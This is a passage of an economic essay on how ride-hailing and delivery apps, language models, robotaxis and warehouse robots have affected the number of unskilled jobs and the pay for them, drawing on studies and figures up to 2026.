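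The true increase was probably smaller. From 2017, some ride-hailing companies stopped filing forms for drivers who took in less than $20,000 a year, which left nearly a million people a year out of the records. Delivery companies mostly used another form, with a threshold of $600. If a million drivers were missing in 2019, the number of app workers roughly doubled between 2019 and 2023 instead of tripling. Some of the apparent newcomers may have been drivers who switched to deliveries and so appeared in the records for the first time.

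Deliveries account for most of the growth in app work since 2019. In Chicago, which publishes its own figures, the number of ride-hailing drivers fell by about 60 per cent in 2020 and was still about 20 per cent below its 2019 level in 2024. Deliveries boomed when restaurants closed their dining rooms, and the number of app workers did not fall when the dining rooms reopened. The number grew fastest in rural states that had never had much ride-hailing. Women's share of ride and delivery work rose from 36 to 44 per cent.

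Most app workers do this work on the side. Before the pandemic, about 85 per cent of those in America earned most of their money from an ordinary employer. People who took in less than $20,000 in a year, before paying for fuel and repairs, accounted for nearly all the growth in rides and deliveries since then.

DoorDash's figures suggest that its delivery workers spend little time on the job on average. The company reported that more than 8 million people worldwide made deliveries for it in 2024 and earned over $18 billion, or about $2,250 each. At an assumed $20 an hour, that is about two hours of work a week. Together, the 8 million would have worked as many hours as 450,000 full-time workers. Since labour demand is a number of hours, counting everyone who made a delivery greatly exaggerates how much demand the apps created.

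Uber reported 3.9 million drivers in late 2018 and more than 8 million drivers and couriers by early 2025. Many of them also work for DoorDash or another competitor, so adding the companies' totals would count many people twice.

China and India have more people doing such work, but their official figures measure different things. China's transport ministry had issued 5.1 million licences to ride-hailing drivers by the end of 2022 and 6.6 million a year later, to people ranging from full-time drivers to those who hardly drive at all. The official trade union federation counts 84 million Chinese workers in "new forms of employment", a much broader group that includes lorry drivers and parcel couriers. In India, the government's policy institute NITI Aayog estimated that 7.7 million people did gig work in 2020–21, about 1.5 per cent of the workforce. It inferred this from a general labour survey,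 not a direct count of app workers.

### New work and work that moved

Some app workers took over trips that taxi drivers would otherwise have made. In a 2018 paper, Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey studied the arrival of Uber in American cities. The number of taxi drivers employed by firms did not fall, but competition lowered their hourly earnings by about 10 per cent. The number of self-employed drivers rose by about half. Most of the app driving jobs therefore did not replace existing ones, at least in the early years.

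The origin of restaurant delivery work is harder to trace. Pizzerias had employed their own drivers for decades, and some handed this work to the apps. Much of the apps' delivery work must be new, because many other restaurants had not offered delivery before.

The tax records also cover freelance and contract work outside the apps, which shrank while app work grew. The number of these workers who reported a business on their tax return fell by 11.5 per cent between 2018 and 2023, with declines in most industries. As a result, contract work of all kinds rose only from about 11.2 to 11.3 per cent of the workforce, far less than the growth of app work alone would suggest. Garin and colleagues do not show that the same people moved from other contract work to the apps.

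### What happens to hourly earnings

A driver's earnings depend on how many other drivers are on the road. *Impact of Congestion Charge and Minimum Wage on TNCs* (2020), a model of ride-hailing in San Francisco, uses a simple formula for average earnings before expenses:

hourly earnings = rides per hour × payment per ride ÷ number of drivers

The table applies it to Manhattan figures from *Regulating TNCs* (2019), another model of the industry. The second and third rows show hypothetical changes.

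| | Rides per hour | Payment per ride | Drivers | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan figures | 11,220 | $10.20 | 5,089 | $22.49 |
| Payment rises by 10% | 11,220 | $11.22 | 5,089 | $24.74 |
| Higher earnings attract 10% more drivers | 11,220 | $11.22 | 5,598 | $22.49 |

In the last row, each ride pays more than at the start, but drivers earn the same per hour because they spend longer waiting. If the higher price also puts off some passengers, drivers end up worse off.

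Something very similar happened when Uber changed its fares in American cities. Jonathan Hall, John Horton and Daniel Knoepfle found that a higher fare raised drivers' hourly earnings at first, but that the gain had largely disappeared within about eight weeks. Drivers were working more hours and spending a smaller share of them carrying passengers. Hall worked for Uber, as Knoepfle had, but the finding is not flattering to the company, since it means drivers gain little from a fare increase.

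*Drivers learn city-scale dynamic equilibrium* (2020), a study of taxi records, found the same pattern in conventional taxis, where a thousand more drivers in service lowered average revenue by $2.53 an hour. Taxi firms have a limited number of cars, which limits this effect, but apps usually have no such limit. In 2023 several Chinese cities stopped issuing ride-hailing licences or warned newcomers that the market was full.

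When nearly anyone can start work the same day, higher demand mostly brings in more workers and does little to raise each worker's earnings, as the handloom weavers found two centuries earlier.

### Cheap labour, subsidies and employment rules

Critics of the apps attribute their growth less to software than to poor workers, investors' money and a gap in employment law. All three helped. App companies in the United States treat drivers as independent contractors, so minimum wages, overtime pay and sick leave do not apply to them, and the companies do not pay into unemployment insurance. Uber also made an operating loss every year until 2023, so investors were covering part of the cost of each trip.

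Needing money clearly affected who joined. Garin and colleagues found that workers from industries with more unemployment in 2020 were more likely to start working through an app. But desperation doesn't seem to have been the main cause, because more people joined than left in 2021 and 2022, when restaurants and warehouses were short of staff and raising pay. Part of the attraction is that a parent with two free hours in the evening can make deliveries but can't easily get a two-hour shift in a warehouse.

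The end of the subsidies provides a better test of whether demand depended on them. Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, after raising prices and cutting costs. It completed 6.9 billion trips, including deliveries, in 2019 and 11.3 billion in 2024. If people had used the service only because investors were subsidising it, the number of trips would have fallen. But the fall in Chicago's driver numbers suggests that ride-hailing alone did less well than the worldwide total implies, although the pandemic and working from home also reduced travel there.

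Drivers bore some of the cost of making the companies profitable. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) examined the pay of Uber drivers in Britain before and after the company began setting prices and pay separately for each trip. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 per cent, and on some trips the company took more than half. Drivers' average hourly pay fell when adjusted for inflation, and in some months they spent more time waiting than driving passengers.

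According to *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025), the amount Chicago passengers paid per hour of driving rose sharply in early 2021, peaked that August, and then fell gradually while other prices kept rising. Fares do not directly measure drivers' pay, but drivers are unlikely to have gained much if passengers were paying less in real terms.

Falling pay and rising numbers of workers fit both explanations. Software made the work easier to enter, and weak legal protection let companies pass the effect of that competition on to workers. In the model behind the Manhattan figures, without a minimum, drivers' hourly earnings fall by a third from busy to quiet hours, while the company's share of each fare falls by only about 7 per cent.

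### Minimum pay

The apps do not seem to depend entirely on avoiding employment rules. In February 2021 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay, and Uber stayed in business. It accepted the ruling but applied the minimum wage only from the moment a driver accepts a trip. A driver who spends half her logged-in time waiting for trips can therefore be paid £14 an hour by Uber's measure but earn £7 for each hour she is logged in.

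New York City's rule of 2019 took waiting time into account. It set the minimum payment for a ride as follows:

minimum payment = (63.1 cents × miles + 28.7 cents × minutes) ÷ utilisation rate

A ride of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes paid the driver at least $23 at the original utilisation rate of 58 per cent, and would have to pay at least $26.69 at 50 per cent. A company with many idle drivers could therefore have to pay more for every ride. Uber and Lyft responded by closing their apps to new drivers and stopping existing ones from logging in at quiet times. The city had also limited the number of new vehicle licences. Drivers' pay rose, and the services continued to operate.

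At the end of 2023 New York introduced a minimum pay rate for restaurant couriers too, starting at $17.96 an hour before tips. The city reported that their total hourly earnings rose substantially, although tips fell sharply after some apps began asking for them only once the customer had paid. The number of deliveries kept growing. The companies again restricted when people could work, so some couriers earned more while others struggled to get any hours.

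In January 2024, Seattle tried a different rule, which set a minimum payment for each delivery based on time and distance but did not limit the number of couriers. Yuan An, Andrew Garin and Brian Kovak found that pay per delivery rose, but tips fell and established couriers made fewer deliveries, so their monthly earnings did not rise. These couriers also spent more unpaid time waiting and driving between jobs.

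The formula for hourly earnings explains most of the difference between the two cities. Seattle raised the payment per job, but couriers then competed harder for fewer orders, which cancelled the gain. New York made the companies pay for waiting time, which gave them a reason to limit the number of couriers. Customers kept ordering at the higher price, which is good evidence that they valued the service enough to pay for better wages. But the rule raised wages partly by leading companies to turn away people who wanted the work, and easy entry had been one of the main things the apps offered unskilled workers.

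## 2022–2026: language models reach office work before manual work

Language models, AI systems that read and write text, have left driving and carrying to people, as the delivery apps did. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they have become able to draft letters, summarise contracts, write software and answer customers' questions. Economists had classed most of this as non-routine work that computers could not do. Cleaning, caring and serving food also counted as non-routine, and people still do most of that work.

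The older ranking of tasks assumed that programmers had to write out every step. Engineers instead train a language model on a vast collection of text, adjusting it until it predicts the next word well. It picks up patterns that nobody has stated as rules, such as how to refuse a request politely. This gets round Polanyi's paradox wherever people have left a written record of their work, and office workers leave an enormous one, while cleaners leave almost none. A well-written letter is also a finished product, whereas even a perfect description of how to mop around a chair still needs a person or robot to carry it out.

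### Which jobs are exposed

Economists estimate a job's exposure to language models by going through its tasks. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses a common measure that counts a task in full if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and as half a task if the model would need extra software to do so. Suppose a job has 20 tasks, and the model could save that much time on six by itself and on another eight with extra software. The job's exposure is (6 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ 20, or 50 per cent. The figure describes time saved, so it doesn't show whether the employer will want fewer people.

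In 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, ranked occupations by how far actual work-related use of the company's Claude models covered their tasks. Computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry clerks came near the top. About 30 per cent of American workers, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers, had no measurable exposure.

Many workers exposed to language models have no degree. Observatorio Global UDLAP cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 15.6 million Americans without degrees work in highly exposed jobs. They make up 43 per cent of workers in the most exposed quarter. Language models directly threaten some unskilled work, such as entering data and answering routine calls, which take only weeks to learn.

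### Employment and pay so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the largest American study, uses payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026. It found no sign that AI had displaced workers in the economy as a whole. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

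A gap of 19 per cent between exposed and less exposed jobs can arise from a smaller fall in exposed jobs. If employment in less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, for example, employment in exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to 89, or by 11 per cent. According to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*, total American employment has grown by about 6 per cent since late 2022, and the most exposed occupations have grown too. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors concluded that employers were changing how many people they employed and that wages had not fallen.

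Meng and Chen looked for the same pattern in public data. The table gives their results for 21 states between 2021–22 and late 2025, converted to percentages. The figure for older workers in other industries is calculated from the others.

| Change in employment | Exposed industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24 | −13% | +9% |
| Aged 35–44 | +2% | +7% |

Relative to other industries, those exposed to language models lost about 20 per cent of their young workers and 5 per cent of their older ones, so young workers did about 16 per cent worse than older workers. But Meng and Chen found similar gaps, of about 15 and 18 per cent, after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, long before language models. Exposed industries also cut older workers after those recessions, which they have not clearly done this time.

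In a separate household survey, the gap was about 12 per cent, but it almost vanished when Meng and Chen gave small and large groups of workers equal weight. They conclude that young people probably have less access to exposed jobs, and that the data can't show whether AI is the reason.

The least exposed workers have been doing fairly well. According to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished in September 2026, unemployment among people aged 22 to 34 without degrees had rarely been lower in twenty years. Unemployment among young graduates had been higher only during the pandemic and the slow recovery from the 2007–09 recession. Occupations that involved more physical work and more contact with people tended to have lower unemployment relative to their own past levels.

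These comparisons are with each group's own history, and people with little schooling are still more likely to be out of work. According to Fortune (2026), unemployment in early 2026 was 6.4 per cent among people who had not finished high school and about 2.8 per cent among graduates. In 2006 the rates were 6.9 and 2.2 per cent, so the gap narrowed by about one percentage point.

Youth unemployment has risen since 2023, but from an exceptionally low level. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less exposed to AI. This is a reasonable objection to blaming AI for the whole slowdown, but losing office jobs could also hurt unskilled workers indirectly.

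Low unemployment doesn't prove that demand for unskilled labour rose. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, points out that the number of workers without degrees is falling quickly as older tradespeople retire and fewer immigrants arrive. Nearly a quarter of young people with only a high-school diploma are neither working nor looking for work, so the unemployment rate doesn't count them.

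### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated how far US white-collar employment was below its earlier trend. Their report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, extends the growth from 2005 to 2019 up to the present. On that trend the United States would have had about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It had 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer.

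Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Another 800,000 white-collar jobs that the earlier trend predicted were never created. The researchers say the shortfall came mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job adverts open to beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

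The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole shortfall, because interest rates rose and many companies had overhired during the pandemic. The estimate also depends heavily on the trend. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, perhaps because the population was ageing, almost half of the gap would disappear. The fall since April 2023 does not depend on any trend, so it is firmer evidence that office employment is weak, but it doesn't identify the cause either.

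### How office losses could reach cleaners and waiters

People who can't get office work may apply for jobs in shops, restaurants and warehouses. Suppose 500,000 of them enter an unskilled labour market of 25 million, increasing the number of workers by 2 per cent. If employers buy 0.5 per cent more hours of work for every 1 per cent fall in pay, pay would have to fall by about 4 per cent for all of them to find work. Employment in unskilled jobs would rise while pay fell, as happened after 2000.

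Some graduates do take unskilled jobs. Korn Ferry, a recruitment consultancy, cites a 2024 report that found 52 per cent of graduates were in jobs that didn't require a degree a year after leaving college. But this was a problem well before ChatGPT, and many of those jobs require skill. If competition from graduates were already severe, young people without degrees should have had more trouble finding work than usual in 2026, but they had less. Pay growth for the lowest-paid workers has slowed since 2023, which could reflect such competition or a general fall in hiring.

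Office workers who lose income spend less on restaurants and cleaners. The economist Enrico Moretti estimated in 2010 that each extra skilled job in an American city's tradable industries (those that sell beyond the city) led to about 2.5 more jobs in local services. Losing skilled jobs could similarly reduce service jobs, although the national effect would be smaller, because some of the growth in Moretti's cities came from people moving there. There is little sign of such a decline so far. Restaurants and bars added 59,000 jobs in August 2026, more than a third of US job growth that month. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 to 54 averaged 2.7 per cent in the year to July, so most of the people who usually buy these services still had salaries.

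However, customers or shareholders can spend the money an employer saves. Suppose an insurance company replaces a clerk earning $60,000 with software costing $10,000. She spent 6 per cent of her salary, or $3,600, on restaurants, haircuts and cleaning. If the company passes the $50,000 saving on to its customers and they spend the same proportion on these services, that adds $3,000. If shareholders keep the money and spend only 2 per cent of it this way, that adds $1,000. Whether service workers lose or gain therefore depends on competition between insurers and on whether the clerk finds another job.

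The economist Alex Imas expects spending to move towards teaching, care, hospitality and other work in which customers value dealing with a person. In *The task is not the job*, Garicano summarises experiments in which buyers paid a premium for goods that others could not have, and the premium halved when a machine had made the goods. This is decent evidence about luxury goods but weak evidence about cleaning, since few people would pay extra to have a human mop the floor. Several of the occupations Imas expects to survive, such as nursing and therapy, also take years of training.

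No study has yet measured how much spending on unskilled services has increased because of AI savings in offices. Baumol's reasoning, which explains why cheaper shirts can create work for barbers, makes an increase plausible. But such an increase would require office work to become much cheaper and customers to receive the savings.

### Whether bundling protects simple jobs

How many office jobs disappear depends on whether employers can take tasks out of them. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job made up of two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one task or do that task alone. In a weak bundle, separating the tasks costs little, so AI takes one over and the worker is left with a narrower job. The employer then needs fewer workers unless lower prices increase sales enough to keep them all employed. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks costs too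 much, so the worker keeps both and receives a larger share of what the customer pays.

Travel agents' work was a weak bundle of tasks, because customers could search for flights and buy tickets online without losing anything an agent provided. Employment of travel agents is now more than 60 per cent below its peak around 2000. Those who remained moved into planning expensive trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025.

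A bundle of tasks is stronger when nobody can predict which ones a customer will need. Managers at a customer service company in Hangzhou, China, told Wu that they still needed human agents after two years of using AI, because a routine call could suddenly become delicate. Passing callers back and forth between the software and a person would have cost too much.

The book *Messy Jobs* is about knowledge work, as Capitalisn't's *The One Thing That Could Decide If AI Takes Your Job* notes, but its reasoning also applies to some simple jobs. A home care aide can't know in advance whether a client will need a meal, a bath or someone to talk to, and while helping the client wash, may notice a sore that needs a doctor. Sending a different worker or machine for each task would be awkward. Taking orders at a drive-through is much easier to separate from cooking, and a data entry clerk has little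 else to do once software enters the data.

Strong bundles protect unskilled workers' pay less than skilled workers' pay. An accountant's pay stays high partly because few people can do everything her job requires. Many more people can do a care aide's job, so she lacks that advantage even if no machine can replace her.

A strong bundle of tasks in a complex job can also eliminate a simpler job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* shows in a theoretical model that the most expert worker may keep her job while a less expert colleague, who used to do the automated task, loses hers. Forecasts for accounting fit this pattern. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of American accountants and auditors to grow by 5 per cent over the decade to 2034, and the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6 per cent. Accountants interpret tax law and take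 responsibility for audits, while much of a clerk's work is recording transactions.

Bundles can weaken over time, too. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) points out that AI can make it cheaper to coordinate tasks and share the information they require, so employers may reorganise jobs even if AI can't fully automate any single task. Garicano regards this as the real threat. In the talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he warned that cheaper coordination could leave people with only the shells of their old jobs. More people could then do the work, and pay would fall, much as Autor and Thompson's expertise framework predicts.

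### McKinsey's projection

McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) projects that more than 70 per cent of declining employment in the United States over the next decade could be in the two lowest-paid fifths of jobs. Most of it would be in office support, retail and sales, and transport and logistics. If each fifth contains the same number of jobs, a job in the bottom two would be at least three and a half times as likely to be part of the decline as one in the top three.

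In McKinsey's central estimate, automation removes work equivalent to about 36 million jobs, while economic growth and investment in AI create demand for more than 40 million. About 11 million people (range 6 to 16 million) might have to change occupation. But around 60 per cent of the job growth could be in the top two pay quintiles, and roughly 85 per cent of growing jobs require a credential such as a licence or degree. Only about one in seven of the workers who have to move could do so with little or no retraining. The others might compete for the remaining unskilled jobs.

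These modelled numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly companies adopt automation and how much new demand appears. McKinsey advises companies on automation, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its projection covers robots and other machines as well as language models, which is why transport and logistics jobs appear alongside office support.

The projection is compatible with Garicano, Li and Wu's theory, because many low-paid office jobs are weak bundles. It fits less well with the idea that AI mainly threatens graduates. Employers could shed far more clerks and shop assistants than lawyers, even if language models can help with a larger share of a lawyer's tasks.

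### Unskilled work created by AI

AI developers also pay people for work that hardly existed before. Data labellers mark objects in pictures, compare answers from language models or flag violent text, so that developers can train and test their systems. Some of this work needs specialists, but much of it takes little training. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI through a contractor took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Nasscom, India's software trade association, estimated that about 70,000 Indians worked in data labelling around 2020.

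Robot developers need recordings of physical work, which are harder to find on the internet than text. In 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* described workers in southern India who folded towels over and over while wearing cameras. In 2026 DoorDash launched an app that pays its American couriers for small jobs such as filming themselves washing dishes. There are no reliable figures for how many people film chores or for how many hours.

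Robot developers would have to buy an enormous amount of footage of people doing chores to make a difference to unskilled employment. If a full-time worker records 1,800 hours a year, developers would need to buy 180 million hours of new recordings every year to employ 100,000 people (equal to about 3 per cent of American cashiers). The work could also end once developers had enough examples, and it is meant to produce machines that can do the chores.

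The only broad survey suggests much more new work, but it is hard to interpret. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that YouGov surveyed 1,250 American workers for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in summer 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 6 per cent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI. Six per cent of the workforce would be nearly 10 million people, which is hard to believe, so some respondents probably counted ordinary jobs that now involve AI. The question gave both data labellers and compliance specialists as examples, so the answers don't show how many of the new jobs were unskilled.

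### Informal work in Latin America

In poorer countries, software can't yet do some of the office work it could do in the United States, because firms lack digital records or reliable connections. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used a language model to judge which of 18,797 tasks current technology could automate in each of 124 economies. The share ranged from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China. Clerical jobs were exposed to automation even in the poorest countries.

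People who lose such jobs often can't afford to stay unemployed. About half of workers in Latin America, and more than two-thirds in Bolivia, Peru and Honduras, have informal jobs, such as street selling or unregistered cleaning, which lack the usual legal protection. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models how cheaper imported AI affects such an economy. In the model, registered firms use AI, equipment and formal workers, while the informal sector uses only labour and sells local services.

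If AI easily replaces formal workers, firms want fewer of them and more people turn to informal work. Each newcomer adds less output than the one before, just as another fruit seller adds little on a street that already has ten. If AI instead makes formal workers more useful, firms hire more of them and pay more. The informal sector may then lose workers to better jobs, but it also gains customers with more money to spend.

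The model's simulations use typical figures for Latin America, so they can't establish which outcome is more likely. The model also treats the country as a single household and lets people move freely between formal and informal work at the same wage, so it can't be used to identify which workers lose. The number of street sellers could grow under either outcome, because office workers have more to spend at the stalls or because former office workers open stalls of their own.

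## 2020–2026: driverless cars and robots reach manual work

Driving in traffic, picking one item out of a crowded bin and tidying a kitchen all depend on sight or touch, and nobody can write out the rules for them. Engineers now train machines on examples instead, much as they train language models on text. By 2026 driverless cars were carrying paying passengers in more than 20 cities and robots were handling goods in large warehouses. These machines still did only a small part of the work, and they needed people to look after them.

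### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars track their surroundings with cameras, radar and laser sensors, and software predicts what other road users will do and steers and brakes accordingly. Ride-hailing apps had already taken over finding customers, choosing routes and collecting fares, so driving was most of what remained of a taxi driver's job.

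According to Waymo (2026), it provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and by February 2026 it was providing over 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas. By September the service was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The fleet reached 4,000 cars in October. Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

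In December 2025, Waymo expected to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026 (Waymo, 2025). In February 2026, each of its 3,000 cars was providing about 133 rides a week. At that rate, 4,000 cars would provide about 530,000 rides a week, and a million rides would take 7,500 cars. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) mentions a target of 8,000 cars for the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

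Driverless cars still provide few rides compared with human drivers. Uber completed 11.3 billion trips in 2024, including deliveries, and Waymo's 400,000 rides a week in February would amount to about 0.2 per cent of that over a year. If a busy city driver completes two rides an hour, Waymo's weekly rides would have taken about 200,000 hours of driving, or the work of 5,000 full-time drivers. A fleet of 20,000 equally busy cars would do the work of about 33,000. London alone has nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers, according to The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026).

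Growth has also been uneven. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from filings to the state regulator, that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, 50 per cent more than a year earlier but only 8 per cent more than at the previous peak in April. Rides had dropped over the summer, when Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

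Waymo's cars drove 47.9 per cent of their miles in the third quarter without a passenger, up from 41.1 per cent in the second. They had a passenger for about 52 per cent of their miles, compared with the 64 per cent that Cramer and Krueger found for Uber drivers in Los Angeles a decade earlier. Empty driving is more of a problem for Waymo than for Uber, because Uber's drivers usually bear the loss when they wait for a passenger, whereas Waymo has to pay for its own idle cars.

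Sources disagree about whether driverless taxis are cheaper to run than traditional taxis. *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) estimated that they already are. The consultancy BCG puts their cost above that of traditional taxis, and in some markets above $8 a kilometre. The 2024 paper found that the result depends mostly on how much of the time a car is in use and how far it drives in a year, so a model that assumes busy cars can easily give a lower cost than one based on a half-empty fleet.

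Passengers have not yet saved much either. The International Energy Agency found that driverless rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in both the United States and China, although the gap has narrowed (cited in Salvador, 2026, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*). The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). That loss includes other ventures and a lot of development work, so it doesn't measure the loss per ride. Until rides get cheaper, though, the productivity effect has little chance to create jobs elsewhere.

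### What has happened to human drivers

Most of the evidence comes from Gridwise, a company that tracks the earnings of ride-hailing drivers. Gridwise Analytics (2026) found that from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025, drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.32 per cent in five cities with driverless taxis (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) and by 2.56 per cent nationally. A driver in those cities who used to make 20 trips in a ten-hour day would now make about 19, and about half of that fall would probably have happened without driverless taxis.

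The pattern for pay is more complicated. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* covers the share of each fare that the app company keeps (the fee rate) over the two years to the second quarter of 2026.

| Place | Change in the app companies' fee rate |
|---|---|
| Nationwide | Up 7% |
| Los Angeles | Down 3% |
| Phoenix | Down 13% |
| Austin | Down 18% |
| Atlanta | Down 29% |
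| San Francisco | Down 46% |

In San Francisco, the typical passenger paid $16.95 in both years, but the typical fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64. Drivers there earned 16 per cent more per quarter. The most likely reason is that Uber and Lyft could not raise fares without losing customers to Waymo, and had to pay enough to keep drivers available. In Los Angeles, where the companies hardly reduced their share, drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data reported by Tidmarsh (2026) in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*.

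Gridwise warns that it cannot separate the effect of driverless cars from other changes in these cities. The data also cover only five cities, which were not typical to begin with.

Hourly earnings are a poor measure of how far driverless cars have reduced demand for drivers, because they also depend on how many drivers share the rides. If driverless cars take 10 per cent of a city's rides and 10 per cent of its drivers quit, the remaining drivers earn as much per hour as before, even though demand for drivers has fallen by a tenth. Because people can easily start and stop driving, the fall should appear mainly in hours worked, as it has in Los Angeles.

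Some driverless rides may be additional trips rather than replacements for human-driven ones. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used emailed receipts to compare Uber customers who had started using Waymo with customers in the same places who never had. Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate in both groups, while the Waymo users took 11 per cent more rides in total. This suggests they mostly added Waymo rides to their usual Uber rides. But the sample included only 268 Waymo users, who were unusually heavy users of ride-hailing and so may differ from the customers Waymo attracts as it grows.

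Molla's *Uber says it’s doing better in markets where it has autonomous vehicles* reports that Uber told investors its business in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta was growing more than twice as fast as in the rest of the country, and that drivers' earnings were growing faster there too. But Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) describes the Atlanta drivers' union reporting lower pay and longer waits since Waymo's launch there in June 2025. Waymo had only dozens of cars in Atlanta in September 2025, so it could hardly have caused a citywide boom or slump by then.

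### Warehouses and deliveries

In October 2025 the *New York Times* described internal Amazon documents on replacing warehouse labour with robots. Amazon then employed almost 1.2 million people in the United States. Its automation team expected that by 2027 the company could avoid hiring more than 160,000 people it would otherwise need. Executives had told the board that the number could exceed 600,000 by 2033, although they expected to sell twice as many products by then. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans.

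Most of these are jobs that Amazon would never create, not jobs that it would cut. If it sold twice as many goods with the same 1.2 million workers, the growth in sales would exactly offset the labour saved on each item. Demand for labour would then stay the same at Amazon but not across the whole economy, because some of the extra sales would come from shops that would then need fewer staff.

Some warehouses would employ fewer people. The documents described one near Atlanta, with about 4,000 workers, that was due to handle 10 per cent more goods after conversion with up to 1,200 fewer people. Output per worker there would rise by up to about 57 per cent.

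The robots were expected to save about 30 cents on each item, which is 1.5 per cent of the price of a $20 item. Even if Amazon passed on the whole saving and the price elasticity of demand were 2, sales would rise by only 3 per cent. Any doubling of Amazon's sales would therefore have to come almost entirely from other causes.

Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had a million robots. Most of them carry shelves, carts or parcels across a warehouse floor, which is much easier than picking up an unfamiliar object. But Amazon has also introduced Vulcan, a robot arm with a sense of touch that puts goods into crowded fabric bins and takes them out. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about 75 per cent of the kinds of items the company stocks. It works on the highest and lowest shelves, where people have to climb or bend, and passes difficult items to a human worker.

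Delivery robots remain much rarer than couriers. Starship Technologies, one of the largest operators, had about 2,700 small wheeled robots in late 2025 and had made 9 million deliveries in its history, while DoorDash handled roughly 7 million orders a day in 2024. Pavement robots work best on university campuses and in other places with short distances and wide paths. They also stop at the kerb, so customers have to come down and collect the food, taking over part of a paid worker's job as they do at self-checkout.

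### General-purpose robots

A driverless car or a shelf-carrying robot does one kind of work. Developers of general-purpose robots hope to build a machine that can switch tasks as a worker does, often with a human shape so that it can use ordinary stairs, tools and doors. Such a robot would threaten far more unskilled work, because someone who lost one simple job might find the same machine doing the next one.

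Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. This is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration because the robot did real factory work. But it was a proof of concept with a limited set of tasks, and the success rate does not measure how long each attempt took or how often somebody had to step in.

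A robot that handles 60 parts an hour and fails on four in every hundred will fail about every 25 minutes. If it detects the failure and tries again, it loses only a few seconds, but if it drops a part into the machinery, the line may stop. Failures also become more likely over longer jobs. If each step succeeds 96 per cent of the time and the robot can't correct its mistakes, it completes a ten-step job only 66 per cent of the time (0.96^10) and a 20-step job 44 per cent of the time.

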